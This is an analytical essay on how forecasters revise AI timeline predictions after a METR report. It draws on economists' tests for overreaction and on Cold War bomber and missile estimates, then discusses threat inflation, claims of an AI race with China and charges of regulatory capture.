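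### One signal, counted several times

The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November were mostly reacting to the same report, so their revisions do little to confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest single influence on their forecast, and Mowshowitz described many other people reconsidering their dates in response to it. Several of the alternative extrapolations also used data from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, or Anthropic is unusual, most of these forecasts will be wrong together.

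The forecasters also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo moved his forecast in February 2025 because of Lifland's argument and in August 2025 after talking to Greenblatt. A year later he chose a slower doubling time for uplift than the staff surveys suggested, partly out of deference to both. Cotra thanked all three for helping with her article on the METR report. Greenblatt had earlier thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which argued that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true.

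Consulting well-informed colleagues usually improves a forecast, and here it has worked in both directions, since Greenblatt's influence lengthened Kokotajlo's timeline. It does make agreement less informative. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

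Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Adding 95 more like them would raise that number only to about 1.25. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but the forecasters share evidence and consult each other often, which suggests that it is high.

In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and largely the same data, but their medians for AC were more than two years apart because they chose different inputs and made different allowances for errors in the model. By November both thought SAR would probably arrive within the same year. METR's estimate may have been strong enough evidence to outweigh their earlier differences, or the forecasters may all have given one report too much weight. Comparable measurements from inside OpenAI or Google would help show which explanation is right, because they would not depend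 on Anthropic's benchmarks or on what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

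## Telling overreaction from sound updating

METR's report moved some AI forecasts by years, and the 1955 flypast helped to quadruple a forecast of jet bombers. Whether a revision was an overreaction depends on how much the forecasters had learned, so we can't tell from its size alone. Economists have developed ways to judge this, some of which work even when nobody can say how much a given piece of news should have changed the forecast.

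### How far one event should move a belief

Suppose that in 1957 an analyst sees a 30% chance that the Soviet Union is running a crash missile programme. She thinks a satellite launch that autumn is 90% likely if it is and 50% likely if it isn't. When Sputnik goes up, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives her new belief in these invented circumstances:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%

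The launch was 1.8 times as likely with a crash programme as without one, and that ratio determines how far she should move her estimate. Jumping to 80% would make sense only if the launch were more than nine times as likely with a crash programme. Moving to just 32% would be an underreaction.

The size of the surprise doesn't affect this calculation. If she had thought the launch 9% likely with a crash programme and 5% likely without one, Sputnik would have surprised her greatly, but the ratio would still be 1.8 and she should still end at 44%. However, an event that was unlikely under every theory she considered may mean that she has overlooked another, which is a reason to be less sure of all of them.

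Sound updating can also reverse a belief. Suppose the analyst then sees so few missile tests that the count is ten times as likely without a crash programme as with one. Her belief should fall from 44% to about 7%, even though she was right to raise it earlier.

In practice nobody knows the true ratios, but a reader can calculate the ratio a revision implies and judge whether it is plausible. The implied ratio is found by converting both probabilities to odds and dividing the new odds by the old. When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research cut his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, he treated the evidence from 2025 as about half as likely if full automation would arrive by then as if it would not. That seems reasonable, given that the leap had not appeared.

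### Dates that recede

Some forecasts recede so steadily that they look like a joke: the event is always five years away. This need not be an error. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year and the median is five years off. If it hasn't arrived after a year, the future looks exactly as it did before, so the median is again five years off. The chance of arrival by the original date is 1 − 0.5^(years left / 5):

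| Years passed without arrival | Median date | Chance of arrival by year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 5 | 50% |
| 1 | Year 6 | 43% |
| 2 | Year 7 | 34% |
| 3 | Year 8 | 24% |
| 4 | Year 9 | 13% |

The forecaster has lost confidence in the original date at the right speed. She would be wrong to keep giving that date a 50% chance after two quiet years, unless she had since seen signs of faster progress.

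This defence weakens with time. If the forecaster was right about the hazard rate, there was a 25% chance of ten quiet years and about a 6% chance of twenty. A long wait is therefore evidence that the hazard rate is lower than she thought, and her median date should then move later by more than a year for each year that passes.

A sound forecast can also rise steadily while nothing happens. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the last three days. If the chance of a gaffe is 50% each day, his chance of winning starts at 12.5%. Each day without one doubles it, to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. An observer who saw only those three increases might think the forecaster had updated too slowly, but a gaffe on any of the days would have sent the forecast to zero.

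A forecaster can also revise a forecast without changing its date. Daniel Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. With a constant hazard rate, it would have moved to 2029, so he must have either expected the hazard rate to rise as 2027 approached or seen enough progress to offset the two-year shift.

### Revisions that predict revisions

A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this principle into a test for fixed-event forecasts:

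this revision = a + b × previous revision + noise

If forecasters use everything they know, b is zero. A positive b means they underreact, revising gradually after news, while a negative b means they tend to overshoot and then reverse. Nordhaus found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, which examined about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982, likewise found that forecasters responded slowly to shocks and avoided large, rapid changes.

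American forecasts of how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1960 look like a clear case of this. They fell every time they changed. With tankers included, the midpoint of the forecast range fell from 950 in January 1957 to 500 that November and 150 in December 1958. The last forecast was 135, though it may leave tankers out.

Three falls in a row are not much evidence, however, because they would happen one time in eight if each revision were equally likely to go up or down. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling forecasts of several events, because Nordhaus's test has little power with only a few forecasts. Pooling would help less here because the cuts for different years all came from the same change of mind. When the agencies cut their forecast for mid-1960 in December 1958, they also cut the one for mid-1961 from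 500 to 200 and the one for mid-1962 from 500 to 250.

The bomber forecast's downward drift could have been sound updating, like the upward drift in the politician's chances, only if the agencies had also seen some chance of a huge increase. Suppose they had been 90% sure in January 1957 that their forecast would soon fall to 500. To justify publishing 950 anyway, they would have had to believe there was a 10% chance that it would jump to 5,000.

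The documents are better evidence than the statistics. Sherman Kent's office already doubted the forecast in May 1957 but advised waiting, so officials could predict the direction of the next revision six months before they made it. By Nordhaus's standard, the published forecast was out of date, though the officials' private beliefs may not have been.

The answer also changes if the series starts earlier. In 1954 the agencies expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, and in March 1956 they expected 700 heavy bombers of both types. John Eisenhower's comparison of the later estimates gives 250–450 for the same date in the 1957 estimate and 100–150 in the 1958 one. The forecasts count slightly different aircraft, but they rose steeply and then fell in two steps, back close to the 1954 figure. The agencies overreacted to the Soviet air displays and then underreacted to their own counts.

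### Errors that follow revisions

With the outcome in hand, a critic can also ask whether revisions went too far or not far enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used this equation:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

Suppose b is 0.5 and a forecast has just gone up by 10. On average, the outcome will be 5 above the new forecast, so the forecaster underreacted. If b is −0.2, the outcome will on average be 2 below the new forecast, so the forecaster overreacted.

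Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs that average forecasts respond too little to news. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, then ran the test on individual forecasters as well, using 22 series of forecasts for the American economy. For the average forecast, b was positive in 17 of the 22. For individuals it was negative in 14. Here are some of the results:

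| Quantity forecast | b for the average forecast | b for individual forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

Most people can overreact while their average underreacts if they know different things. Suppose four forecasters each learn a different fact, and each fact justifies moving a forecast by six months. Someone who knew all four facts would move their forecast by two years. If each forecaster moves by nine months, all of them have overreacted to what they know, but their average has moved by nine months instead of two years.

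A National Intelligence Estimate was a sort of average of several agencies' views, so an estimate that changed slowly doesn't prove that the agencies were slow to react. The Air Force and the Army each reacted strongly to evidence that the other discounted, so averaging their views dampened both reactions. AI forecasters share much of their evidence, so averaging dampens their reactions less. If they all overreact to one report, their average will also move too far.

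To apply the test to the bombers, take the outcome as 185, the middle of the later CIA figure:

| Forecast for mid-1960 | Number | Revision | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1957 | 950 | – | −765 |
| November 1957 | 500 | −450 | −315 |
| December 1958 | 150 | −350 | +35 |
| NIE 11-8-59 | 135 | −15 | +50 |

In November 1957 the agencies cut 450 aircraft from their forecast and needed to cut another 315. Part of that shortfall may not have been their fault, because Soviet planners had perhaps not yet decided against a large force. The agencies' cut in December 1958 was almost exactly right.

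A bias toward alarm would explain why the agencies were slow to cut their bomber forecasts, but not why they were just as slow to raise their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s.

Random error can make forecasters seem to overreact more than they do. If a forecaster accidentally writes down a number that is too high, the revision goes up and the later error goes down, which looks like overreaction in the equation. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions for one quarter with errors for another, and still found strong overreaction among individuals.

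Nobody can yet run this test on forecasts of advanced AI, since the milestones haven't arrived.

### Movement without learning

Augenblick and Rabin's own test needs neither an outcome nor any view of what the news meant. They call the sum of squared changes in a probability its movement. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster the two are linked:

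expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

A sound forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be growing more certain. If her probability for an event goes from p to q, the movement is (q − p)², and her uncertainty falls from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q). The movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Her next probability must equal her present one on average, or she would change it now, so p − q averages zero and the movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

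The imaginary Sputnik analyst obeys the rule:

| What she sees | Chance beforehand | New belief | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 62% | 44% | 0.018 | −0.036 |
| No launch | 38% | 8% | 0.049 | 0.137 |
| Average | – | 30% | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The launch leaves her less certain than before, because it takes her nearer to 50%. The averages match all the same.

If a forecaster goes from 50% to 20% and then to 60%, her movement is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, but her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. Her movement is 25 times the fall in her uncertainty, which looks like strong evidence of overreaction.

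A forecaster whose beliefs move more than her certainty grows has not necessarily overreacted, because the two match only on average, over all the paths her beliefs might have taken. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a forecaster starts at 50% and receives two clues, each of which is right 75% of the time. The clues conflict 37.5% of the time. Her belief then goes to 75% or 25% and returns to 50%. Her total movement, measured in squared changes, is 0.125, and she is no more certain than before, even though she updated correctly. When the clues agree, she gains more certainty than she moves, which makes up the difference on average.

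Augenblick and Rabin prove that a movement of about 2.07 is enough to reject sound updating with 95% confidence from a single path that starts at 50%. They believe the real threshold is nearer 1.31. After her first fall, the forecaster would have to swing between 20% and 60% eight times to pass even the lower threshold.

The test becomes powerful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 20%. The two were nearly equal for prices in a large sports betting market. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found a far larger imbalance in a survey of the wages people expected, where movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty.

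Noise can inflate these figures. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents' beliefs, points out that an error in one stated belief affects two successive moves in opposite directions, so a belief stated too high looks like a jump followed by a retreat. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that small errors have little effect. For noise alone to produce the 20% excess, a belief of 50% would have to be reported as anything within a range nearly 50 points wide.

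A bomber forecast is a quantity, not a probability, so it has no natural scale, and a change of 400 aircraft might be large or small depending on how unsure the forecaster was at the start. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared revisions to such a forecast should on average add up to the fall in its variance, where variance is the square of the forecaster's expected typical error. The squared revisions to the mid-1960 forecast add up to about 325,000, or 570². That total would be ordinary if, in January 1957, the agencies had expected a typical error of 570 aircraft. If they had expected a typical error of 150, it would be 14 times what they should have expected, which can happen to a sound forecaster at most 7% of the time.

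The main text gave one number and no range, so the later revisions embarrassed the Air Force more than they embarrassed the agencies that had dissented.

### The AI medians

The AI Futures Project's record of its members' forecast dates is long enough for a rough version of Nordhaus's test. Excluding changes too small to distinguish from rounding, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each revised their medians eight times between the start of their records and April 2026. Kokotajlo moved earlier four times, later three times, then earlier again. Lifland moved earlier five times, later twice, then earlier again. In each series, five of the seven pairs of consecutive revisions were in the same direction.

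That hints at underreaction, but seven coin tosses would produce at least five matches 23% of the time. The two records can't be combined into a stronger case, because the two men share evidence and persuade each other. The milestones also changed over time.

A sound forecaster's median may drift in a predictable direction, even though her probability for a fixed date should not. For the milestone with a constant hazard rate and a median of year 5, there is a 76% chance that it won't have arrived after two years, in which case the median will be year 7, and a 24% chance that it will have arrived, on average at about year 1. Weighted by their probabilities, these dates average about year 5.5, so she should expect her median to slip by about half a year. Her mean date, a little after year 7, should not slip on average, but forecasters seldom publish a mean because a small chance of a very late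 arrival can dominate it.

Some of the shift to later dates in 2025 was therefore predictable. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. With a constant hazard rate, a year without the event moves the median one year later, so disappointing evidence and changes to his methods must account for the other two and a half years or so. The many forecasts that moved earlier went against this drift, so they needed evidence to justify them.

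The movement test requires probabilities for one fixed date, which are mostly missing from the record. Suppose that Kokotajlo's probability of human-level AI by the end of 2030 was 50% in November 2020, 75% in November 2022, 50% in January 2026 and 85% in November 2026. Only the 50% figures come from his own statements, and those concerned different milestones. The movement would be about 0.25 and the fall in uncertainty about 0.12. Even with those reversals, the movement would be far below the 1.31 needed to conclude that he overreacted.

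Kokotajlo and colleagues reminded readers in April 2026 that they had promised to update "in both directions". Updating in both directions doesn't distinguish sound forecasters from those who overreact to everything, because both should expect to do it.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Experiments can also help us guess when overreaction is likely. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far. They therefore treat most news as moderately strong, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

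In the first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades, and had to estimate which deck it came from. When the decks were nearly alike, a card was very weak evidence, and people treated it as about twice as strong as it was. When the decks were very different, people updated too little.

The pattern held in more natural settings. Another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. A similar pattern appeared in about 20 years of trading in options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Traders' implied beliefs moved too much when the options were months from expiring, and by about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

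The researchers measure the strength of evidence, S, as the natural logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule. Their results from the card experiment fit this curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

Applied to someone who starts at 30%, it gives:

| Ratio | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32% | 33% |
| 1.8 | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | 81% | 69% |
| 20 | 90% | 76% |

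By coincidence, the invented Sputnik launch has almost exactly the strength at which people get it right.

These findings fit the bomber gap fairly well. The agencies gave a lot of weight to ten aircraft flying in circles, which were weak evidence about production in 1960, and were reluctant to use the factory counts, which were much stronger evidence. The fit is less impressive because it is easy to say in hindsight which evidence was strong. The theory also assumes that people notice the news and know whether it should raise or lower their estimates. The bias was smaller among people with more practice at the task, so professional analysts might do better than strangers recruited online.

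Still, a forecast of something years away has to rely mostly on weak evidence, such as one new model or one disappointing benchmark. The experiments and the options market suggest that people overreact to this kind of evidence. They are more likely to underreact to strong evidence, which is rare.

### Two charges against the November revisions

In November 2026, as forecasters reacted to METR's report, Mowshowitz agreed that shorter timelines were right but worried that some people were now treating full superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He also thought that many of the revisions were overdue corrections of an earlier "failure to update".

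Both charges can be true, even of the same person. Suppose the evidence by the summer justified a 30% chance of some milestone, but a forecaster was still at 15%. METR's report then justified going from 30% to 45%, and the forecaster jumped to 60%. Of the 45-point rise, 15 points corrected the earlier underestimate, 15 were a sound response to the report, and 15 were overreaction.

It is hard to show that the AI Futures Project overreacted. Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 was more likely than not, and Mowshowitz thought it was slightly less likely than not. He would have been surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. Their estimates might differ by only ten percentage points, and no test could show that a gap of that size was an error.

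In August, Lifland saw a 10% chance of an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than a SAR, by June 2027. Suppose that implied a 15% chance of a SAR by the end of that year. To raise that to just over 50%, he would have needed evidence almost six times as likely if a SAR was coming in 2027 as if it wasn't. METR's central estimate could be that strong, because a SAR in 2027 would almost require AI to be speeding up research substantially by late 2026. If the true speed-up was nearer 1.3, the estimate was much weaker evidence. Judging by the curve from the card experiment, an ordinary person given the stronger evidence would have stopped at about 40%.

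To support the charge of lateness, Mowshowitz asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" The question applies Nordhaus's principle, under which anyone who expected METR to confirm a large speed-up should have shortened their timelines before it did.

The AI Futures Project's models had all but ruled out the speed-up that its members later inferred. People who had heard what AI company employees were saying should probably have left more room for it. Outsiders had reason to discount those claims, though not to ignore them, because AI companies have an interest in making their progress sound impressive. Anthropic's public statement in August had also been more cautious.

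METR's evidence also supports some claims more strongly than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, because the speed-up was larger than he had expected and growing faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which depends on whether AI's improvements to itself would keep accelerating without more computing power. METR's report addresses that question less directly. A forecaster who shifted both beliefs equally would probably have got at least one of them wrong.

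The next few revisions will help show whether forecasters overreacted in November. If they soon move their dates later by more than the passage of time explains, without news of slower AI progress, they probably did. If they keep moving to earlier dates because of evidence they could have anticipated, Mowshowitz's complaint about late updating will apply again.

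## Threat inflation and the charge that AI warnings repeat it

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Political scientists have studied it mainly through the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, though *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (Cavanaugh, 2007) also counts early estimates of the Soviet threat as an example. Critics now make the charge against both the warning that AI itself is dangerous and the warning that China will win a race to build it. People who think one of these warnings is inflated often believe the other.

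### Inflation, deflation and error

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". They admit that many scholars, including some contributors to their book, find the definition imperfect. To apply it, someone has to decide what a disinterested analyst would have thought, and the word "attempt" leaves it unclear whether the definition covers people who raise a false alarm in good faith.

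Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives four signs that distinguish inflation from ordinary caution. Threat deflation is the opposite fault, presenting a danger as smaller, more distant or less certain than the evidence supports. Each of Kaufmann's signs has a mirror image:

| Sign of inflation | Matching sign of deflation |
|---|---|
| Claims more alarming than disinterested experts would find plausible | Claims more reassuring than they would find plausible |
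| Worst-case answers to many questions that have little to do with one another | Best-case answers to many such questions |
| Stricter standards for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence | Stricter standards for alarming evidence |
| Circular arguments for danger: he has the weapons because he is hostile, and he is hostile because he has the weapons | Circular arguments for safety: the AI is safe because a careful company released it, and the company is careful because its AI is safe |

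By these tests, a forecast can be badly wrong without being inflated. The forecast of 800 Soviet heavy bombers was several times too high, but in the same decade the agencies underestimated Soviet military spending and the medium-bomber force, so they were not always assuming the worst. The Air Force came closer to inflation in 1961, when it counted new suspected missile sites as evidence but not the loss of old ones. The low forecasts of Soviet missiles in the mid-1960s look more like error than deflation, because even the Air Force, which had strong reasons to forecast high, expected too few.

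### Why people inflate threats

The simplest explanation for threat inflation is self-interest. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an expansive foreign policy brings large benefits to a few groups and spreads its costs so thinly over everyone else that hardly anyone organises against it. A missile manufacturer will therefore lobby in Washington with little opposition from taxpayers, who each lose only a few dollars. Thomas Lanphier, who thought the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests, worked for the company that made the Atlas missile.

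Officials can inflate a threat more easily when they control information about it. In Kaufmann's account of the Iraq debate, the Bush administration publicised the intelligence that favoured war and suppressed the rest. An October 2002 intelligence estimate concluded that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction unless provoked, but officials kept saying that he could not be deterred. Kaufmann blames the officials, not the analysts. He thinks they succeeded partly because the president has great authority in foreign policy, because the press, independent experts and the opposition failed to challenge them, and because the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the public less sceptical. In *Correspondence*, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) offered competing explanations of why public debate had not stopped the war.

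The missile gap doesn't fit this account well. President Eisenhower was one of the sceptics, and the alarm came largely from the Air Force, senators, contractors and RAND analysts. Secrecy helped spread the alarm in a different way, by keeping the other agencies' doubts from RAND.

Worst-case reasoning can lead people to overestimate a threat even when nobody stands to gain. Realists, who explain foreign policy by states' need for security, point out that leaders can never be sure what a rival intends, so they prepare for the worst. According to Thrall and Cramer, realists expect the largest overestimates after surprises, when leaders are most uncertain and the stakes seem highest. Many realists also doubt that anyone can tell at the time which estimates are too extreme to be plausible. This is a serious problem for Kaufmann's first sign. It is a smaller problem for the other three, which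 concern how people argue and can be checked before the outcome is known.

People also make sincere mistakes about threats. They interpret ambiguous facts to fit their expectations and tend to keep beliefs they have already formed. They also tend to attribute a rival's actions to its character and their own to circumstances, so the rival's new weapons look aggressive while their own look defensive. On a Lawfare podcast, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University described Americans worrying that China was catching up in military AI, while people in China worried that they were still behind and that the gap might be widening.

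Honest error is hard to separate from self-interest, because people can sincerely come to believe what suits them. If somebody profits from a warning, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the person is lying, let alone that the warning is false.

### How estimates harden as they travel

The summary of the 1958 missile estimate that reached the White House omitted a footnote calling the figure of 500 ICBMs arbitrary. In early 1959, Congress heard that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. That ratio would also hold only if Soviet factories built as much as they could and the American programme stayed as planned, but those conditions are harder to repeat than the ratio itself.

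Dropping the conditions from a claim can make a danger sound much more likely than it is. Suppose a danger exists only if three independent conditions all hold, and each has an even chance. The danger then has a one-in-eight chance of being real. If three people pass the claim on and each leaves out one condition, the last listener hears a flat statement of fact, although nobody has invented anything.

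Some threat inflation is deliberate. In *War in Iraq*, Freedman (2004) describes a long tradition of people overstating threats to prepare the public for great effort and sacrifice.

Press reports can also make a forecast seem more certain than it was, and a later revision seem larger. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had delayed their prediction. As described earlier, some of the reports compared the scenario's most likely year with later medians. The AI Futures Project lists further errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent and the Mirror also mistook the default dates on the group's website, which were based on Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years, but Lifland's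 median for TED-AI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's, so this confusion alone could have made the delay look much longer.

Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which turned an uncertain forecast about AI's abilities into a confident prediction of extinction. To readers who believed the exaggerated version, any later date looked like an embarrassing retreat, which helped discredit the new forecast. The group deserves some of the blame because it put its most likely year in the scenario's title and, as it acknowledged, did not report its medians very prominently.

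### Mistaken sprints

The best-developed comparison between AI and the missile gap concerns arms races. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* describes two "mistaken sprints", in which the United States rushed to build a weapon because it wrongly thought a rival was doing the same. Many scientists joined the wartime atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Fifteen years later, American experts urged the country to build ICBMs quickly to catch up with a Soviet force that barely existed. On this view, each sprint mainly brought a terrible weapon into the world sooner.

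The Bulletin article applies the lesson to fears of an "AI gap" with China. It argues that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons and that a country could fairly easily fake progress in AI, which might lead rivals to pursue abilities that nobody has. It also points to American strengths at the time, including the supply of advanced chips and the fact that more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and did so.

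Others have since made the same point. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, challenged the idea of an "AI arms race" on the CNAS podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025). *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down are misreading Chinese capabilities. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has adopted the language of a race. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) notes that a January 2026 memorandum ordering the American military to become an "AI-first" force mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, as something that needs no argument.

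Evidence suggests that China has been pursuing different goals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main plan for AI focuses on spreading existing applications through the economy and never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government had not tried to pool the country's computing power for one large project. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

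This is good evidence about present policy but weaker evidence about what China will do next. Soviet leaders had decided against building many of their first ICBM, but by 1975 they had 1,601 launchers for later models. The heads of several Chinese AI companies already say they want to build AGI, and the government could change its policy before American analysts noticed.

The examples of mistaken sprints also cannot show how often such fears are mistaken, because they include only false alarms. A fair sample would include the first Soviet atomic bomb, which arrived years before American experts expected, and the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s. It would also include cases where a false belief created a real threat. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat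 on the treaty banning such weapons.

The Bulletin article accepts that not every sprint is a mistake, and that the atomic scientists were right to act as they did given what they knew in 1942. Those who carried on after the evidence changed are harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the bomb project, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Rotblat was the only scientist to do so. For AI, the lesson is to keep checking whether the rival is still racing, more than to refuse to start a race.

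### A lead is not an arrival date

The comparison with the missile gap works well against the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but hardly at all against the claim that AI will soon be able to do AI research. The missile gap was a claim about weapons that a hostile government was hiding, whereas warnings about loss of control mostly concern systems that American companies are building and already using themselves. If China were not racing at all, we would learn very little about when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, because the strongest evidence for early dates comes from inside an American company.

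Beliefs about a rival can affect when AI arrives. If American companies slowed down because they stopped fearing China, AI would arrive later, so an exaggerated fear of China could make a forecast of early arrival come true.

"Ahead" has many meanings, too. Daily Caller (2025) declared that China was "winning", but its examples were the owner of a social media platform and two shopping companies. A country could lead in online shopping while trailing badly in the most advanced models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead refers to, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance. He finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

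Even estimates of the American lead in models vary widely. An article in The Cipher Brief puts it at two to three months. A speaker on the Stanford FSI panel *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* spoke of six to nine months, and Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve. The speaker added that once models become capable enough, what a follower can do matters as well as how far behind it is. If the technology can cause a catastrophe, a country can still cause one with models that are six months behind.

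Some people think the comparison with missiles makes the danger look too small. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues that the United States could always have built more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union, but that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so Brose has an interest in the conclusion, but his argument should still be answered on its merits.

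Suppose one country follows exactly the same path as another, six months behind. It will reach every milestone six months later, however fast progress becomes, so self-improving AI does not by itself make the delay any longer. What can grow is the difference between them at a given moment:

| Time for AI's abilities to double | Leader's advantage after a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times |
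| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Brose is right that a short lead could briefly become a very large advantage. The advantage would become permanent only if the leader used those months to stop the follower, or if the follower was progressing more slowly, perhaps because it had fewer chips. The American lead in missiles in 1961 did not stop the Soviet build-up that followed. Another article in The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. That is reassuring as long as the AI does not help them absorb it faster.

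Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner's survival if the owner lost control of it. And it would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, which is when control is likely to be hardest. They think countries would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to, so a false report that a rival is racing can do great harm. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

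Their argument is strong against people who accept all its premises, but weaker against someone who wants a modest lead in AI for economic reasons and doesn't expect a sudden leap.

### Who gains from a warning

The other charge is that warnings about AI risk are inflated. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and in the second part of his essay, in November, he proposed a law to bring one about. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for the industry's own benefit. Sacks was suggesting that Anthropic talks about danger to get rules that will hold back its competitors.

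The plan's contents only partly support this. Risk assessments and outside tests cost a large company a smaller share of its income than a small one. But a compulsory wait before using a new model for research burdens the leading company most, though it might also help preserve that company's lead if everyone has to wait equally. So the rules could help Anthropic or hurt it, and neither result would be evidence of whether the risk is real.

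The same suspicion applies to people who play the risk down. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta has funded a group that ran advertisements about the race with China and whose head opposes separate state laws on AI. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million for candidates who favour the industry. In January 2025 Sacks himself cited a strong new Chinese model as evidence that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI. The publication Transformer describes him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, all of which develop AI.

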